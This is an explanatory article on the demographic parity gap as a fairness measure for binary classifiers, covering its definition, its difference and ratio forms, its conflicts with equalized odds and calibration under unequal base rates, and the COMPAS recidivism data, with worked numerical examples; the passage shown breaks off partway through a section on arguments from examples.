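# The demographic parity gap as a fairness measure: unequal base rates, label imbalance and the COMPAS recidivism data

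## What a demographic parity gap measures

The demographic parity gap is a fairness measure for models that sort people into two classes, such as defendants who will and will not be arrested again. It is the difference between the rates at which a model gives a certain prediction to two groups, such as men and women. If a hiring model recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the gap is 10 percentage points. A model with a gap of zero satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity. The measure is about as old as research on discrimination in machine learning. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists it as the "mean difference" and describes it as the most popular measure in the field's early work. It is still in everyday use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports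 it for all eight settings studied, which range from criminal justice to farm loans and school grades.

### Two groups and four kinds of case

A binary classifier is a model that takes facts about a person and returns either 1 (the positive prediction) or 0 (the negative one). The label is the recorded outcome that the model tries to predict, also 1 or 0.

In an invented example, a college runs a demanding evening course. Last year it admitted all its applicants, 100 from group 0 and 100 from group 1, so it knows who finished. The college now runs a model on their application forms to see how well it would have predicted who finished. The label is 1 for someone who finished, and the prediction is 1 for someone the model marks as likely to finish. Next year the college will offer a place to each applicant with a positive prediction.

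Setting each prediction beside its label gives four kinds of case. A table that counts them is a confusion matrix.

| Kind of case | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: predicted to finish, finished | 40 | 20 |
| False positive: predicted to finish, dropped out | 20 | 10 |
| False negative: predicted to drop out, finished | 10 | 5 |
| True negative: predicted to drop out, dropped out | 30 | 65 |
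| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Here it is 50% in group 0 (40 + 10 finishers) and 25% in group 1 (20 + 5), a base-rate gap of 25 points. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the positive prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. It is 60% in group 0 (40 + 20) and 30% in group 1 (20 + 10).

Label imbalance means that one label value is much rarer than the other, and group imbalance means that one group has many fewer members than the other. The college's data have little label imbalance (75 of 200 people finished) and no group imbalance. Both are different from a base-rate gap. Two groups can have very different base rates even when the labels split evenly overall, and they can have identical base rates when only one person in a hundred has the positive label.

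### The difference and the ratio

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give the formal definition. A classifier satisfies demographic parity if its prediction is statistically independent of group membership, and the size of any departure is

gap = |P(prediction = 1 | group 0) − P(prediction = 1 | group 1)|

where the upright stroke inside each bracket means "given". For the college's model the gap is |0.60 − 0.30| = 0.30, or 30 points. The outer strokes drop the sign, so the number alone does not show which group has the higher rate. Some authors keep the sign for that reason.

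The parity ratio divides the lower of the same two selection rates by the higher, which gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means parity. With more than two groups, the gap and the ratio are usually calculated from the highest and lowest selection rates. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, takes this approach. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* does the same for a hiring model tested on 1,200 made-up applicants. The model selects 22.6% of the men, 14.9% of the women and 10.8% of the non-binary applicants, so the gap is 0.12 and the ratio 0.48. Both figures compare men with non-binary applicants, so the women's rate could lie anywhere between the other two without changing either number.

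The difference and the ratio can rank two cases in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a gap of half a percentage point and a ratio of 0.75, while the second has a gap of 17 points and a ratio of 0.81. Only the first falls below the common benchmark of 0.8, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, although its practice affects far fewer Black applicants.

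There are reasonable arguments for reporting the gap as a difference and for reporting it as a ratio. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because a fixed difference can hide a disproportionate burden when rates are low. Dividing the higher rate by the lower gives 1 + gap / lower rate, which for a fixed gap grows without limit as the lower rate approaches zero. A two-point gap matters little between 58% and 60%, but between 1% and 3% it means one group's rate is three times the other's. Than concedes that a few people can change the ratio greatly when both rates are very low, and therefore sets a minimum value for the denominator. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites Žliobaitė's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret.

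The choice between the difference and the ratio matters more when a fixed threshold is used. Narla follows common practice in treating a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. A model that flags 5% of one group and nobody in the other would meet that standard, even though its parity ratio is zero. It is probably safest to report both selection rates, since readers can calculate the difference and the ratio from them but cannot work out the rates from either measure alone.

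### A formula without the label

The gap is calculated from predictions and group membership, without the true labels. Fairlearn's function for the gap takes the true labels as its first input, but according to the guide, "true values are ignored", so any list of the right length would give the same answer.

This makes the gap easy to compute. An auditor needs only the predictions and each person's group, and can have a result on the day the model makes its predictions, without waiting two years if the label is rearrest within two years. Sometimes the label is never observed. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that a person whom a court keeps in jail before trial has no chance to be rearrested, and that a bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Error rates for such people are unknown, although the decisions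 are on record. A recorded label can also be a poor one. Arrest records depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes, so a measure that uses them inherits their flaws.

The demographic parity gap does not show an auditor whether the predictions are right. Suppose the college discovers that a clerk reversed all 200 labels. Correcting them reduces the model's number of correct predictions from 155 to 45, but the gap is still 30 points. Raghavan and Kim describe all tests that compare selection rates as "insensitive to accuracy".

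A model can therefore have a gap of zero and still treat groups very unequally. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) gives the example of a model that screens insurance claims, where the negative prediction, "legitimate", is the one a claimant wants. The original model passes 42% of the men's claims and 67% of the women's. An adjusted version passes 67% of each, so the gap is zero. A third of the claims in each group are actually illegitimate, so the base rates are equal too. But the adjusted model flags 12 of the 36 men, wrongly in nine cases, and 9 of the 27 women, wrongly in three. Its flags are wrong 75% of the time for men and 33% of the time for women, a difference that the selection rates do not reflect.

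The formula also leaves out everything else about people. Žliobaitė groups the gap with measures that treat all individuals as alike and count every difference in rates, whatever might explain it. Conditional versions compare only people who match on some further characteristic. In the hiring example in *Group Fairness Metrics*, the overall gap is 12 points, but it is 4 points among applicants with the lowest score on a job-related test, 19 among those with the middle score and 33 among those with the top score. The last figure is shaky because the top-scoring applicants include only 22 non-binary people, but the overall gap clearly combines quite different situations.

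### Three measures that use the label

Most of the argument over demographic parity sets it against three other criteria, all of which need the label.

Equalized odds holds when the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label who get a negative prediction.

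Predictive parity holds when positive predictions turn out right equally often in each group.

Calibration applies to the scores that many models give people, for example from 1 to 10, before someone turns them into a yes or a no. Scores are calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same observed outcome rate, whatever their group. (Zhao and Gordon use a stricter definition, in which a score of 0.7 must also correspond to an outcome rate of 70%.) The college's model has only two outputs, but they can be treated as a score with two values. Calibration then requires "will finish" to be right equally often in both groups, and likewise for "will drop out".

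| Criterion | Rate to compare | Group 0 | Group 1 | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 60% | 30% | No |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate | 40% | 13% | No |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Finishers among positive predictions | 67% | 67% | Yes |
| Calibration | Finishers among negative predictions | 25% | 7% | No |

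The same set of predictions therefore satisfies predictive parity and one of the two conditions of equalized odds, but fails calibration and demographic parity. The results differ because each criterion uses a different denominator. The selection rate is a share of the whole group. The two error rates are shares of the people with a given outcome. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this comes closest to the view of the people being judged, since a student who would have finished can ask whether other finishers had the same chance of a place. Predictive parity is calculated among people with the same prediction, which is closer to the view of the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome. A course director who cares about empty seats in the spring has no reason to complain, because two thirds of the offers in each group go to finishers. A refused applicant from group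 0 might object that a quarter of the people refused in that group would have finished, against 7% in group 1.

The criteria also differ in how many people each measure is calculated from. Fairlearn's guide computes several measures on a toy set of 18 records in three groups. The parity gap is 0.25. The equalized odds difference, which Fairlearn defines as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, is 1.0, the highest possible value. That value comes from just three people. The only two members of one group with a negative label both got the positive prediction, and the only such member of another group did not. Equalized odds splits each group by label, so its rates have smaller denominators than the selection rate, which uses everyone in the group.

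### When the positive prediction is bad news

In statistics, "positive" means only that the prediction is 1, which may be a benefit or a burden. In Mitchell and colleagues' lending example, 1 stands for repayment and leads to a loan. In their pretrial example, 1 stands for rearrest and leads to detention. A defendant whom a model marks as dangerous therefore adds to his group's "selection rate" just as a successful loan applicant does. Žliobaitė holds that discrimination can arise only where one outcome is better than the other, and someone has to state which is better, because the arithmetic is the same either way. The better outcome isn't always obvious. Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan to someone who cannot repay it may damage that person's credit score.

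Whoever sets up the data also decides which outcome is coded as 1. The college could have built its model to predict dropping out, using the same forms and making the same offers. The positive prediction would then go to 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, and the gap would still be 30 points. Switching the outcome this way never changes the size of the gap, because each group's share of negative predictions is 1 minus its selection rate, and the 1s cancel in the subtraction. They don't cancel in division, so the parity ratio would change from 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 to 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57.

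The effect is large when rates are near 0 or 1. Of Raghavan and Kim's two employers, the selective one rejects 98% of white and 98.5% of Black applicants, so counting rejections instead of hires raises its ratio from 0.75 to 0.99. The other rejects 10% and 27%, so its ratio falls from 0.81 to 0.37. With the same decisions and a benchmark of 0.8, the selective employer fails on hires and passes on rejections, while the other passes on hires and fails on rejections.

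Medical statisticians face this problem in clinical trials, where they can count either deaths or survivals. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical evidence, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain that swapping the event and the non-event only reverses the sign of a risk difference but can change a risk ratio substantially. Their rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome. In hiring, this would mean counting hires at the selective employer and rejections at the other, and both ratios would then fall below 0.8.

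A published ratio of two groups' rates means little unless its author says what the model predicts and which group's rate is the numerator. Some authors always divide the lower rate by the higher, which keeps the ratio at or below 1. Narla instead fixes the order of the groups in advance. In Narla's law school data, the model predicts passing the bar exam, so a ratio of minority to majority rates below 0.8 is bad for the minority. In the lending data, the models predict default, so a ratio above 1 is bad for the group in the numerator.

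### Cut-offs and the COMPAS data

When a model produces a score, the selection rate also depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as positive, so a parity gap is always measured at a particular cut-off. Suppose the college has fewer places and makes offers only to people with very high scores, 30 from group 0 and 10 from group 1. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, while the ratio worsens from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the model and its scores have not changed.

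COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later arrests (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). For most of its analysis, the label was a new arrest within two years, and a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending, so a positive prediction is a burden to the defendant. The data became a standard test case because they are public, they include score, outcome and race for the same people, and the ensuing dispute over racial bias centred on which fairness measure to use. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 81 uses of COMPAS, second only to the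 118 uses of Adult, a set of US census records.

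## Mathematical results: why unequal base rates penalise accurate predictions

A perfect predictor predicts a positive label for exactly the people who have one. Its selection rate in each group therefore equals that group's base rate, and its demographic parity gap equals the difference between the base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another will be rearrested, a perfect predictor has a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing the gap requires changing some of its predictions, and each change makes a correct prediction wrong.

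Researchers had reported since at least 2009 that methods for reducing the gap tend to lose some accuracy. Zhao and Gordon worked out the smallest possible error under parity, and their result holds for every model, regardless of how it works or how much data it learns from.

### A lower bound on the joint error

The joint error is the sum of the two groups' error rates, with each group counting equally whatever its size. Zhao and Gordon's theorem is that any model with exact demographic parity satisfies

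joint error ≥ base-rate gap

The proof is short. It starts inside a single group, with the difference between the selection rate and the base rate. True positives count towards both rates and true negatives towards neither, so only mistakes can separate the two. Each false positive pushes the selection rate up relative to the base rate, and each false negative pulls it down:

selection rate − base rate = (false positives − false negatives) / group size

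The group's error rate is (false positives + false negatives) / group size. The distance between its selection rate and its base rate is the difference between the same two counts, divided by group size. A difference between two counts is never larger than their sum, so this distance can't exceed the error rate. In the college example, group 0 has a selection rate of 60% and a base rate of 50%, a distance of 10 percentage points. The distance is smaller than the 30% error rate because the 10 false negatives offset 10 of the 20 false positives.

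Now put all four rates on a line from 0 to 1 and travel from one group's base rate to the other's, stopping at the two selection rates on the way. The direct route cannot be longer than the route with stops:

base-rate gap ≤ |base rate 0 − selection rate 0| + |selection rate 0 − selection rate 1| + |selection rate 1 − base rate 1|

The first and last terms on the right are at most the error rates of the two groups, and the middle term is the parity gap. Moving the parity gap to the other side gives

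joint error ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

With exact parity, the last term is zero and the bound reduces to the theorem. Each percentage point of parity gap lowers the bound by one percentage point. When the parity gap equals the base-rate gap, the bound must be zero, because a perfect predictor has exactly that parity gap and makes no errors.

Under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference.

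Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in methods that produce "fair representations". These methods convert each person's data into new features that look alike in the two groups, and others can then train whatever models they like on those features. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both groups, every model that uses nothing else satisfies parity, so the bound applies to all of them. If the distributions differ slightly, the parity gap in the formula is replaced by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event defined by the features. A positive prediction is one such event, so no model built only on the features can have a parity gap larger than this distance. The more alike the distributions are, the smaller the distance and the higher the bound on the joint error. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on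 the Adult census data, the joint error rose as the parity gap fell.

They also prove that features that look alike across groups keep the two groups' error rates close if people's outcomes are nearly predictable and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. Both groups may lose accuracy, but neither loses much more than the other.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose a developer knows in advance the outcome of everyone in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. Under exact parity, the developer must select the same share of each group, but can choose that share and then makes as few mistakes as possible. The joint error, which is the sum of the two groups' error rates, must still be at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group's error rate must be 10% or more.

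| Selection rate in both groups | Errors in group 0 (base rate 50%) | Errors in group 1 (base rate 30%) | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 false negatives | None | 20 points |
| 40% | 10 false negatives | 10 false positives | 20 points |
| 50% | None | 20 false positives | 20 points |
| 60% | 10 false positives | 30 false positives | 40 points |

Any common rate from 30% to 50% meets the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. The joint error is the same across this range, but the choice of rate determines how the errors are divided between the groups and between false positives and false negatives.

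When the groups differ in size, the total number of mistakes depends on the common rate of positive predictions. Suppose that group 0 has 800 members, 50% of whom have a positive label, and group 1 has 200 members, 30% of whom do. If the model predicts positive for 30% of each group, it makes 160 mistakes, all of them false negatives in group 0. At a rate of 50%, it makes 40 mistakes, all of them false positives in group 1. At 40%, it makes 100 mistakes, with 80 false negatives in group 0 and 20 false positives in group 1.

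The reason is general. Moving the common rate one point away from the larger group's base rate, towards the smaller group's, creates errors for 1% of the larger group and removes errors for only 1% of the smaller one. Anyone who wants the fewest total errors should therefore match the larger group's base rate exactly. The larger group then has no errors, the smaller group has all of them, and

lowest overall error rate = smaller group's population share × base-rate gap

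which here is 0.2 × 20 points, or 4%. That looks like a modest price for parity, but it is an error rate of 20% in group 1 and zero in group 0. Zhao and Gordon chose to count the groups equally for this reason, since an overall error rate can stay low while a minority suffers a large one.

Whether the smaller group is worse off depends on what the prediction is for. If it decides who gets a loan, the 40 false positives are people who receive money they will not repay. If it predicts rearrest, they are people the model wrongly marks as dangerous. If the smaller group had the higher base rate, its errors would be false negatives instead. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a false positive were more than four times as bad as a false negative, matching the smaller group's rate would do less harm, since 40 false positives would then outweigh 160 false negatives.

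### Parity and equalized odds

So far, the model's errors have been unrestricted. Equalized odds restricts them by requiring the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate to be the same in both groups. It is easier to work with the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 minus the false negative rate, or the share of people with a positive label who get a positive prediction.

A group's positive predictions come from two sources. Its members with a positive label receive them at the true positive rate, and the rest at the false positive rate:

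selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

For group 0 at the college, this is 0.40 + 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.60, as expected. The difference TPR − FPR measures how much the prediction depends on the outcome. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that selects at random.

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then leaves

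parity gap = base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups selects 50% of the first group and 38% of the second. The parity gap of 12 points equals the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the true and false positive rates.

Under equalized odds, the demographic parity gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Demographic parity can therefore hold as well only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, people with a positive label are no more likely to get a positive prediction than people with a negative label, so the prediction carries no information about the outcome.

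By the same formula, a model with equalized odds never has a larger parity gap than a perfect predictor, because |TPR − FPR| is at most 1. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) use this limit in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* to defend features that are distributed similarly in the two groups among people with the same outcome, rather than among everyone. Models built on such features satisfy equalized odds. They can have a parity gap as large as the base-rate gap, so the lower bound on their joint error falls to zero.

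Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate how much error a model must make if it has equalized odds and also a small parity gap. (The title refers to their main theorem, that passing any finite checklist of fairness criteria cannot certify that a model is fair, because some further criterion can still fail.) Let p be the share of positive labels in the data as a whole. Then

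error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / base-rate gap)

The bound follows from the formula for the error rate, p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR. Replacing both weights, p and 1 − p, with the smaller of the two cannot increase the total, so the error rate is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − TPR + FPR). By the previous formula, TPR − FPR is at most the parity gap divided by the base-rate gap, and substituting this gives the bound. The bound is exact when positive labels are the minority and the model makes no false positives.

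If the two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% are the same size, p is 40%. A model with equalized odds and a parity gap of 10 points has an error rate of at least 20%. At 5 points the minimum is 30%, and at zero it is 40%, the same as for a model that predicts "no" for everybody. Parity alone requires an error rate of at least 10%, so adding equalized odds makes the minimum four times as high.

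The factor min(p, 1 − p) keeps the bound small when the outcome is rare. If 4% of people have a positive label, the bound is at most 4%, even though a model that satisfies both exact parity and equalized odds is still useless. A model that predicts a negative label for everyone would be 96% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much parity reduces a model's usefulness in such data.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a version for models that meet neither criterion exactly. In each group,

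|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in TPR and in FPR. To keep a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% when base rates differ by 20 points, a model must accept parity and error-rate gaps that add up to at least 12 points. The developer can choose how to divide the 12 points between the two. If a model already has equalized odds, there is also a crude way to shrink its parity gap, which is to ignore the model for a random share of people and give them all the same fixed answer. Doing this for half of everyone halves the gap to 6 points and halves TPR − FPR to 0.3. Up to a limit that depends on the data, nothing does better by this measure.

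In a COMPAS file of 5,278 Black and white defendants, with two-year recidivism as the label, the base-rate gap is 13.2 points. The smallest possible sum of the two groups' error rates under exact parity is therefore also 13.2 points.

### A mortgage example

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion by drawing lines on a graph. In their invented example, a bank receives 8,000 mortgage applications, too many to investigate, so it uses a model to preselect people who are likely to repay. Of the 6,000 experienced applicants, who have been in the housing market for a long time, 2,000 would repay on time, a base rate of 33%. Of the 2,000 younger applicants, 200 would, a base rate of 10%. The table shows four ways the model might perform, with the rate for experienced applicants listed first.

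| Case | False positive rate | True positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 10% / 26% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| D | 30% / 30% | 45% / 80% | 35% / 35% |

Case A satisfies both criteria, but the bank could do as well by drawing names from a hat. It preselects 1,800 experienced applicants, of whom 600 would repay, and 600 younger ones, of whom 60 would. Those are a third and a tenth, the same as among all applicants. The model in case B is informative and has equalized odds, and the selection rates come apart by 9 points. In case C the selection rates are equal, but a younger applicant who would default is two and a half times as likely to be preselected as an experienced one. In case D the burden falls on experienced applicants who would repay, since the bank preselects 45% of them and 80%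 of their younger counterparts. (The four cases come from four imaginary models, so a comparison of their accuracy would not show what each criterion costs.)

The graph has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If the selection rate is fixed, say at 30%, the identity above becomes the equation of a straight line, and a group's possible points all lie on it. The line slopes downwards because giving more of a fixed number of positive predictions to people who default leaves fewer for people who repay. The slope depends on the base rate. It is −2 for the experienced applicants, who include two defaulters for every person who repays, and −9 for the younger applicants, who include nine.

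Two lines with different slopes cross only once. Bargh and colleagues prove that these lines always cross where TPR and FPR both equal the selection rate, here (30%, 30%). That point is on the graph's diagonal, where a model is no better than chance. Anywhere else, two groups with the same selection rate must have different error rates.

An informative model's possible results lie on a curve above the diagonal, called the ROC curve, which runs from strict cut-offs to lenient ones. Even if both groups have the same curve, the two lines meet it at different points. The line for the younger applicants meets it further along, where there are more false positives and fewer false negatives. To preselect 30% of each group, the bank therefore has to use a more lenient cut-off for the younger applicants.

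The authors, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, report that the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights tests whether each group's share of the people a profiling system preselects matches its share of the population. They show that this test is equivalent to demographic parity. A system can pass it with very unequal error rates or fail it with equal ones. They therefore recommend checking for a base-rate gap before drawing conclusions from the test, even when missing labels mean the gap has to be estimated.

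### Parity and calibration

Calibration also conflicts with parity when base rates differ, even for useless models. If people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group, a group's base rate is the average of those outcome rates over its members' scores. Two groups with the same distribution of scores must therefore have the same base rate. When base rates differ, no score can be calibrated across groups and also have the same distribution in each, as Matsui Smola and Smola show. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30%, a constant score satisfies parity but fails calibration, because the same score corresponds to a different outcome rate in each group.

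Suppose that a model with only two outputs is calibrated, and that in both groups 80% of the people with the positive prediction have a positive label, as do 20% of those with the negative prediction. To average 50%, group 0 must have a selection rate of 50%. To average 30%, group 1 must have one of 17%. The general formula is

parity gap = base-rate gap / (outcome rate among positive predictions − outcome rate among negative predictions)

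The denominator is 0.6 here, so the gap is 33 points. It can never be smaller than the base-rate gap, because the denominator is at most 1. Equalized odds and calibration therefore pull in opposite directions. An imperfect model with equalized odds has a smaller parity gap than a perfect predictor, and an imperfect two-output model with calibration has a larger one. (Between themselves, these two criteria are compatible only for a perfect predictor when base rates differ, a conflict that lies behind the dispute over COMPAS.)

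The result for scores with many values concerns their whole distribution, so a calibrated score can still satisfy parity at a particular cut-off. Suppose that half of group 0 have a score of 0.8 and half have 0.2, while half of group 1 have 0.6 and half have 0, and that each score matches the outcome rate among the people who have it. The base rates are again 50% and 30%, and a cut-off at 0.5 selects half of each group. But the resulting yes-or-no predictions are no longer calibrated, since a "yes" is right 80% of the time in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

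An approximate version applies to scores meant to be read as probabilities. Matsui Smola and Smola compare each group's average score with its base rate. If the base rates differ by 20 points but the average scores differ by only 5, the scores must overstate one group's risk relative to the other's by at least 15 points on average.

### Why the most accurate rule has two cut-offs

Real models estimate probabilities because outcomes aren't known in advance. Without a fairness constraint, a model minimises its expected errors by predicting "yes" for everyone whose probability of a positive label exceeds 50%. Changing a prediction from "no" to "yes" adds 0.10 expected errors for someone with a probability of 45% (0.55 instead of 0.45) and 0.90 for someone with a probability of 5% (0.95 instead of 0.05).

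A developer who has to change one group's selection rate should therefore start with the members closest to the cut-off, working down from it to raise the rate or up from it to lower the rate. This gives the group a new cut-off. Demographic parity requires the two groups' cut-offs to produce equal selection rates, so the cut-offs must differ if one group's probabilities are generally higher than the other's.

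To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the two groups are the same size, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100% in group 0 and from 0 to 60% in group 1. The base rates are then 50% and 30%, as before.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off: cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| One cut-off: selection rate | 50% | 17% |
| One cut-off: expected error rate | 25% | 28% |
| Parity: cut-off | 62.5% | 37.5% |
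| Parity: selection rate | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Parity: expected error rate | 27% | 31% |

With one cut-off, the parity gap is 33 points, compared with a base-rate gap of 20. Many people in group 1 have a probability of 30% or 40%, which adds to the group's base rate but is too low for a positive prediction. An ordinary model's parity gap can therefore exceed the base-rate gap even when its probabilities are exactly right.

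Demographic parity raises this model's overall error rate only from 26.7% to 28.8%, whereas a perfect predictor's would rise from zero to 10% with the same base rates. Zhao and Gordon's theorem can obscure this difference because it bounds a model's error, not the increase in error that parity causes. A model that is often wrong may already be far above the bound without parity. Here, parity raises the joint error from 53 to 57.5 points, while the bound is 20.

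The cut-offs in the table are equally far from 50% because the groups are equally large. In general, the average of the two cut-offs, weighted by group size, is 50% at the optimum. If it were higher, the next people in line for a positive prediction would have a better than even chance of a positive label on average, so raising both selection rates slightly would reduce the errors. If group 0 were four times as large as group 1, the best cut-offs would be about 54% and 33%. The smaller group's cut-off is further from 50%, just as all the errors under perfect information were in the smaller group.

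### Parity without looking at the group

Separate cut-offs mean that two people with the same probability can receive different predictions because they belong to different groups. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this treatment disparity. Impact disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups. Both terms come from work in law and policy. Some researchers have tried to avoid both disparities by using people's group membership to train a model but not to make predictions. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes.

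A group-blind rule is never more accurate than separate cut-offs for each group that give the same selection rates. Once the number of positive predictions in each group is fixed, a rule makes the fewest errors by giving them to the members with the highest probabilities of a positive outcome. A cut-off within each group does this, and a group-blind rule can at best pick the same people.

It usually picks others. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, a single cut-off gives parity only if it selects everyone or no one. To do better, a blind model has to adjust its predictions using features that indirectly reveal the group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with hiring data in which only work experience matters, men have more of it on average, and women tend to have longer hair. A disparate learning process moves towards parity by giving credit for long hair. Some long-haired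 men then get jobs they would otherwise have missed. The hiring rates look fairer, but some short-haired women lose jobs that their experience would have earned them, even though the method was supposed to help women.

Lipton and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants parity does better to use group membership openly. Their argument is strong on both accuracy and transparency, because anyone can inspect two cut-offs, while the weight on hair length is hidden inside a model. But it does not remove the legal and moral objections to treating people differently by group, and separate cut-offs are impossible when group membership is known only during training, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues assume.

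*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the hair-length example to consider how a system affects people's incentives after it is introduced. It concludes that such methods may worsen the injustices they are meant to correct, because they ignore what caused the disparity.

### What the bounds leave open

These limits are all lower bounds, so meeting the conditions for a small error does not guarantee one. Zhao and Gordon state that a sufficiently large parity gap is necessary but not sufficient for a low joint error. Predicting each person's outcome by coin toss gives a parity gap of zero and a joint error of 100 points, five times the bound of 20 points for base rates of 50% and 30%.

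The impossibility results also concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets which found that many models come close to satisfying several incompatible criteria once small differences are allowed. It adds that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while error rates can often be equalized with little or no loss of accuracy. The formulas above also allow near-equality when base rates are close. If base rates differ by 3 points, a model with equalized odds, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has a parity gap of 1.8 points, which few people would notice.

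A more serious limitation is that "error" in every formula means disagreement with the recorded label. Mitchell and colleagues note that if members of one group are more likely to be arrested after committing a crime, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. Suppose that 60% of each of two groups reoffend, and that the police arrest five sixths of the reoffenders in group 0 and half of those in group 1. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%. A model that perfectly predicts arrest has a parity gap of 20 points, while one that perfectly predicts reoffending has no gap. The second model's joint error against the arrest records is still 40 points, because it flags people who reoffended without being arrested. The theorem remains true of the records, but in this case parity does not conflict with accuracy about what people did. Unequal recording can also hide a real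 difference in behaviour.

How far to trust the label depends on the setting. Bargh and colleagues consider loan repayment a reasonably objective label and past hiring decisions a doubtful one. But Mitchell and colleagues mention that bank records leave out informal lending, which has been more common in immigrant communities, and so understate how reliably some people repay. Some of the early work on parity assumed that the labels were tainted. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out to learn from training data that contain unlawful discrimination, and one of their methods changes some of the labels before training. If the labels are tainted, some loss of accuracy against them is intended.

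The mathematical results also don't determine which criterion to give up. Mitchell and colleagues observe that even a perfect record of crime would reflect how a society defines crime, and that every formal definition of fairness has social goals built into it. Dai and Xiao would keep the conflicting measures side by side, since each represents a view of fairness that some people hold. Matsui Smola and Smola would choose according to the use, and suggest that courts might prioritise equal error rates and employers equal selection rates.

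## Arguments from examples: when equal selection rates are fair and when they are not

The formulas show how much error demographic parity adds, but not whether that error is justified. Most people who argue about that use examples. Critics describe cases where equal selection rates plainly wrong someone or unequal rates wrong nobody, while defenders describe accurate models that would repeat an old injustice. Most of the examples on both sides are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different assumptions about what the label records and what people do with the prediction.

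### Careful selection in one group, a lottery in the other

Suppose the college in the earlier example has 100 new applicants from each group, and 50 people in each group would finish the course. The base rates are equal, so parity and accuracy are compatible. The college makes 50 offers to each group. It reads the forms from group 0 closely and chooses applicants from group 1 at random.

| | Group 0 (close reading) | Group 1 (lottery) |
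|---|---|---|
| Offers | 50 | 50 |
| Offers to people who would finish | 45 | 25 |
| Offers to people who would drop out | 5 | 25 |
| Refusals of people who would finish | 5 | 25 |

The parity gap is zero, but a capable applicant has a 90% chance of an offer in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1.

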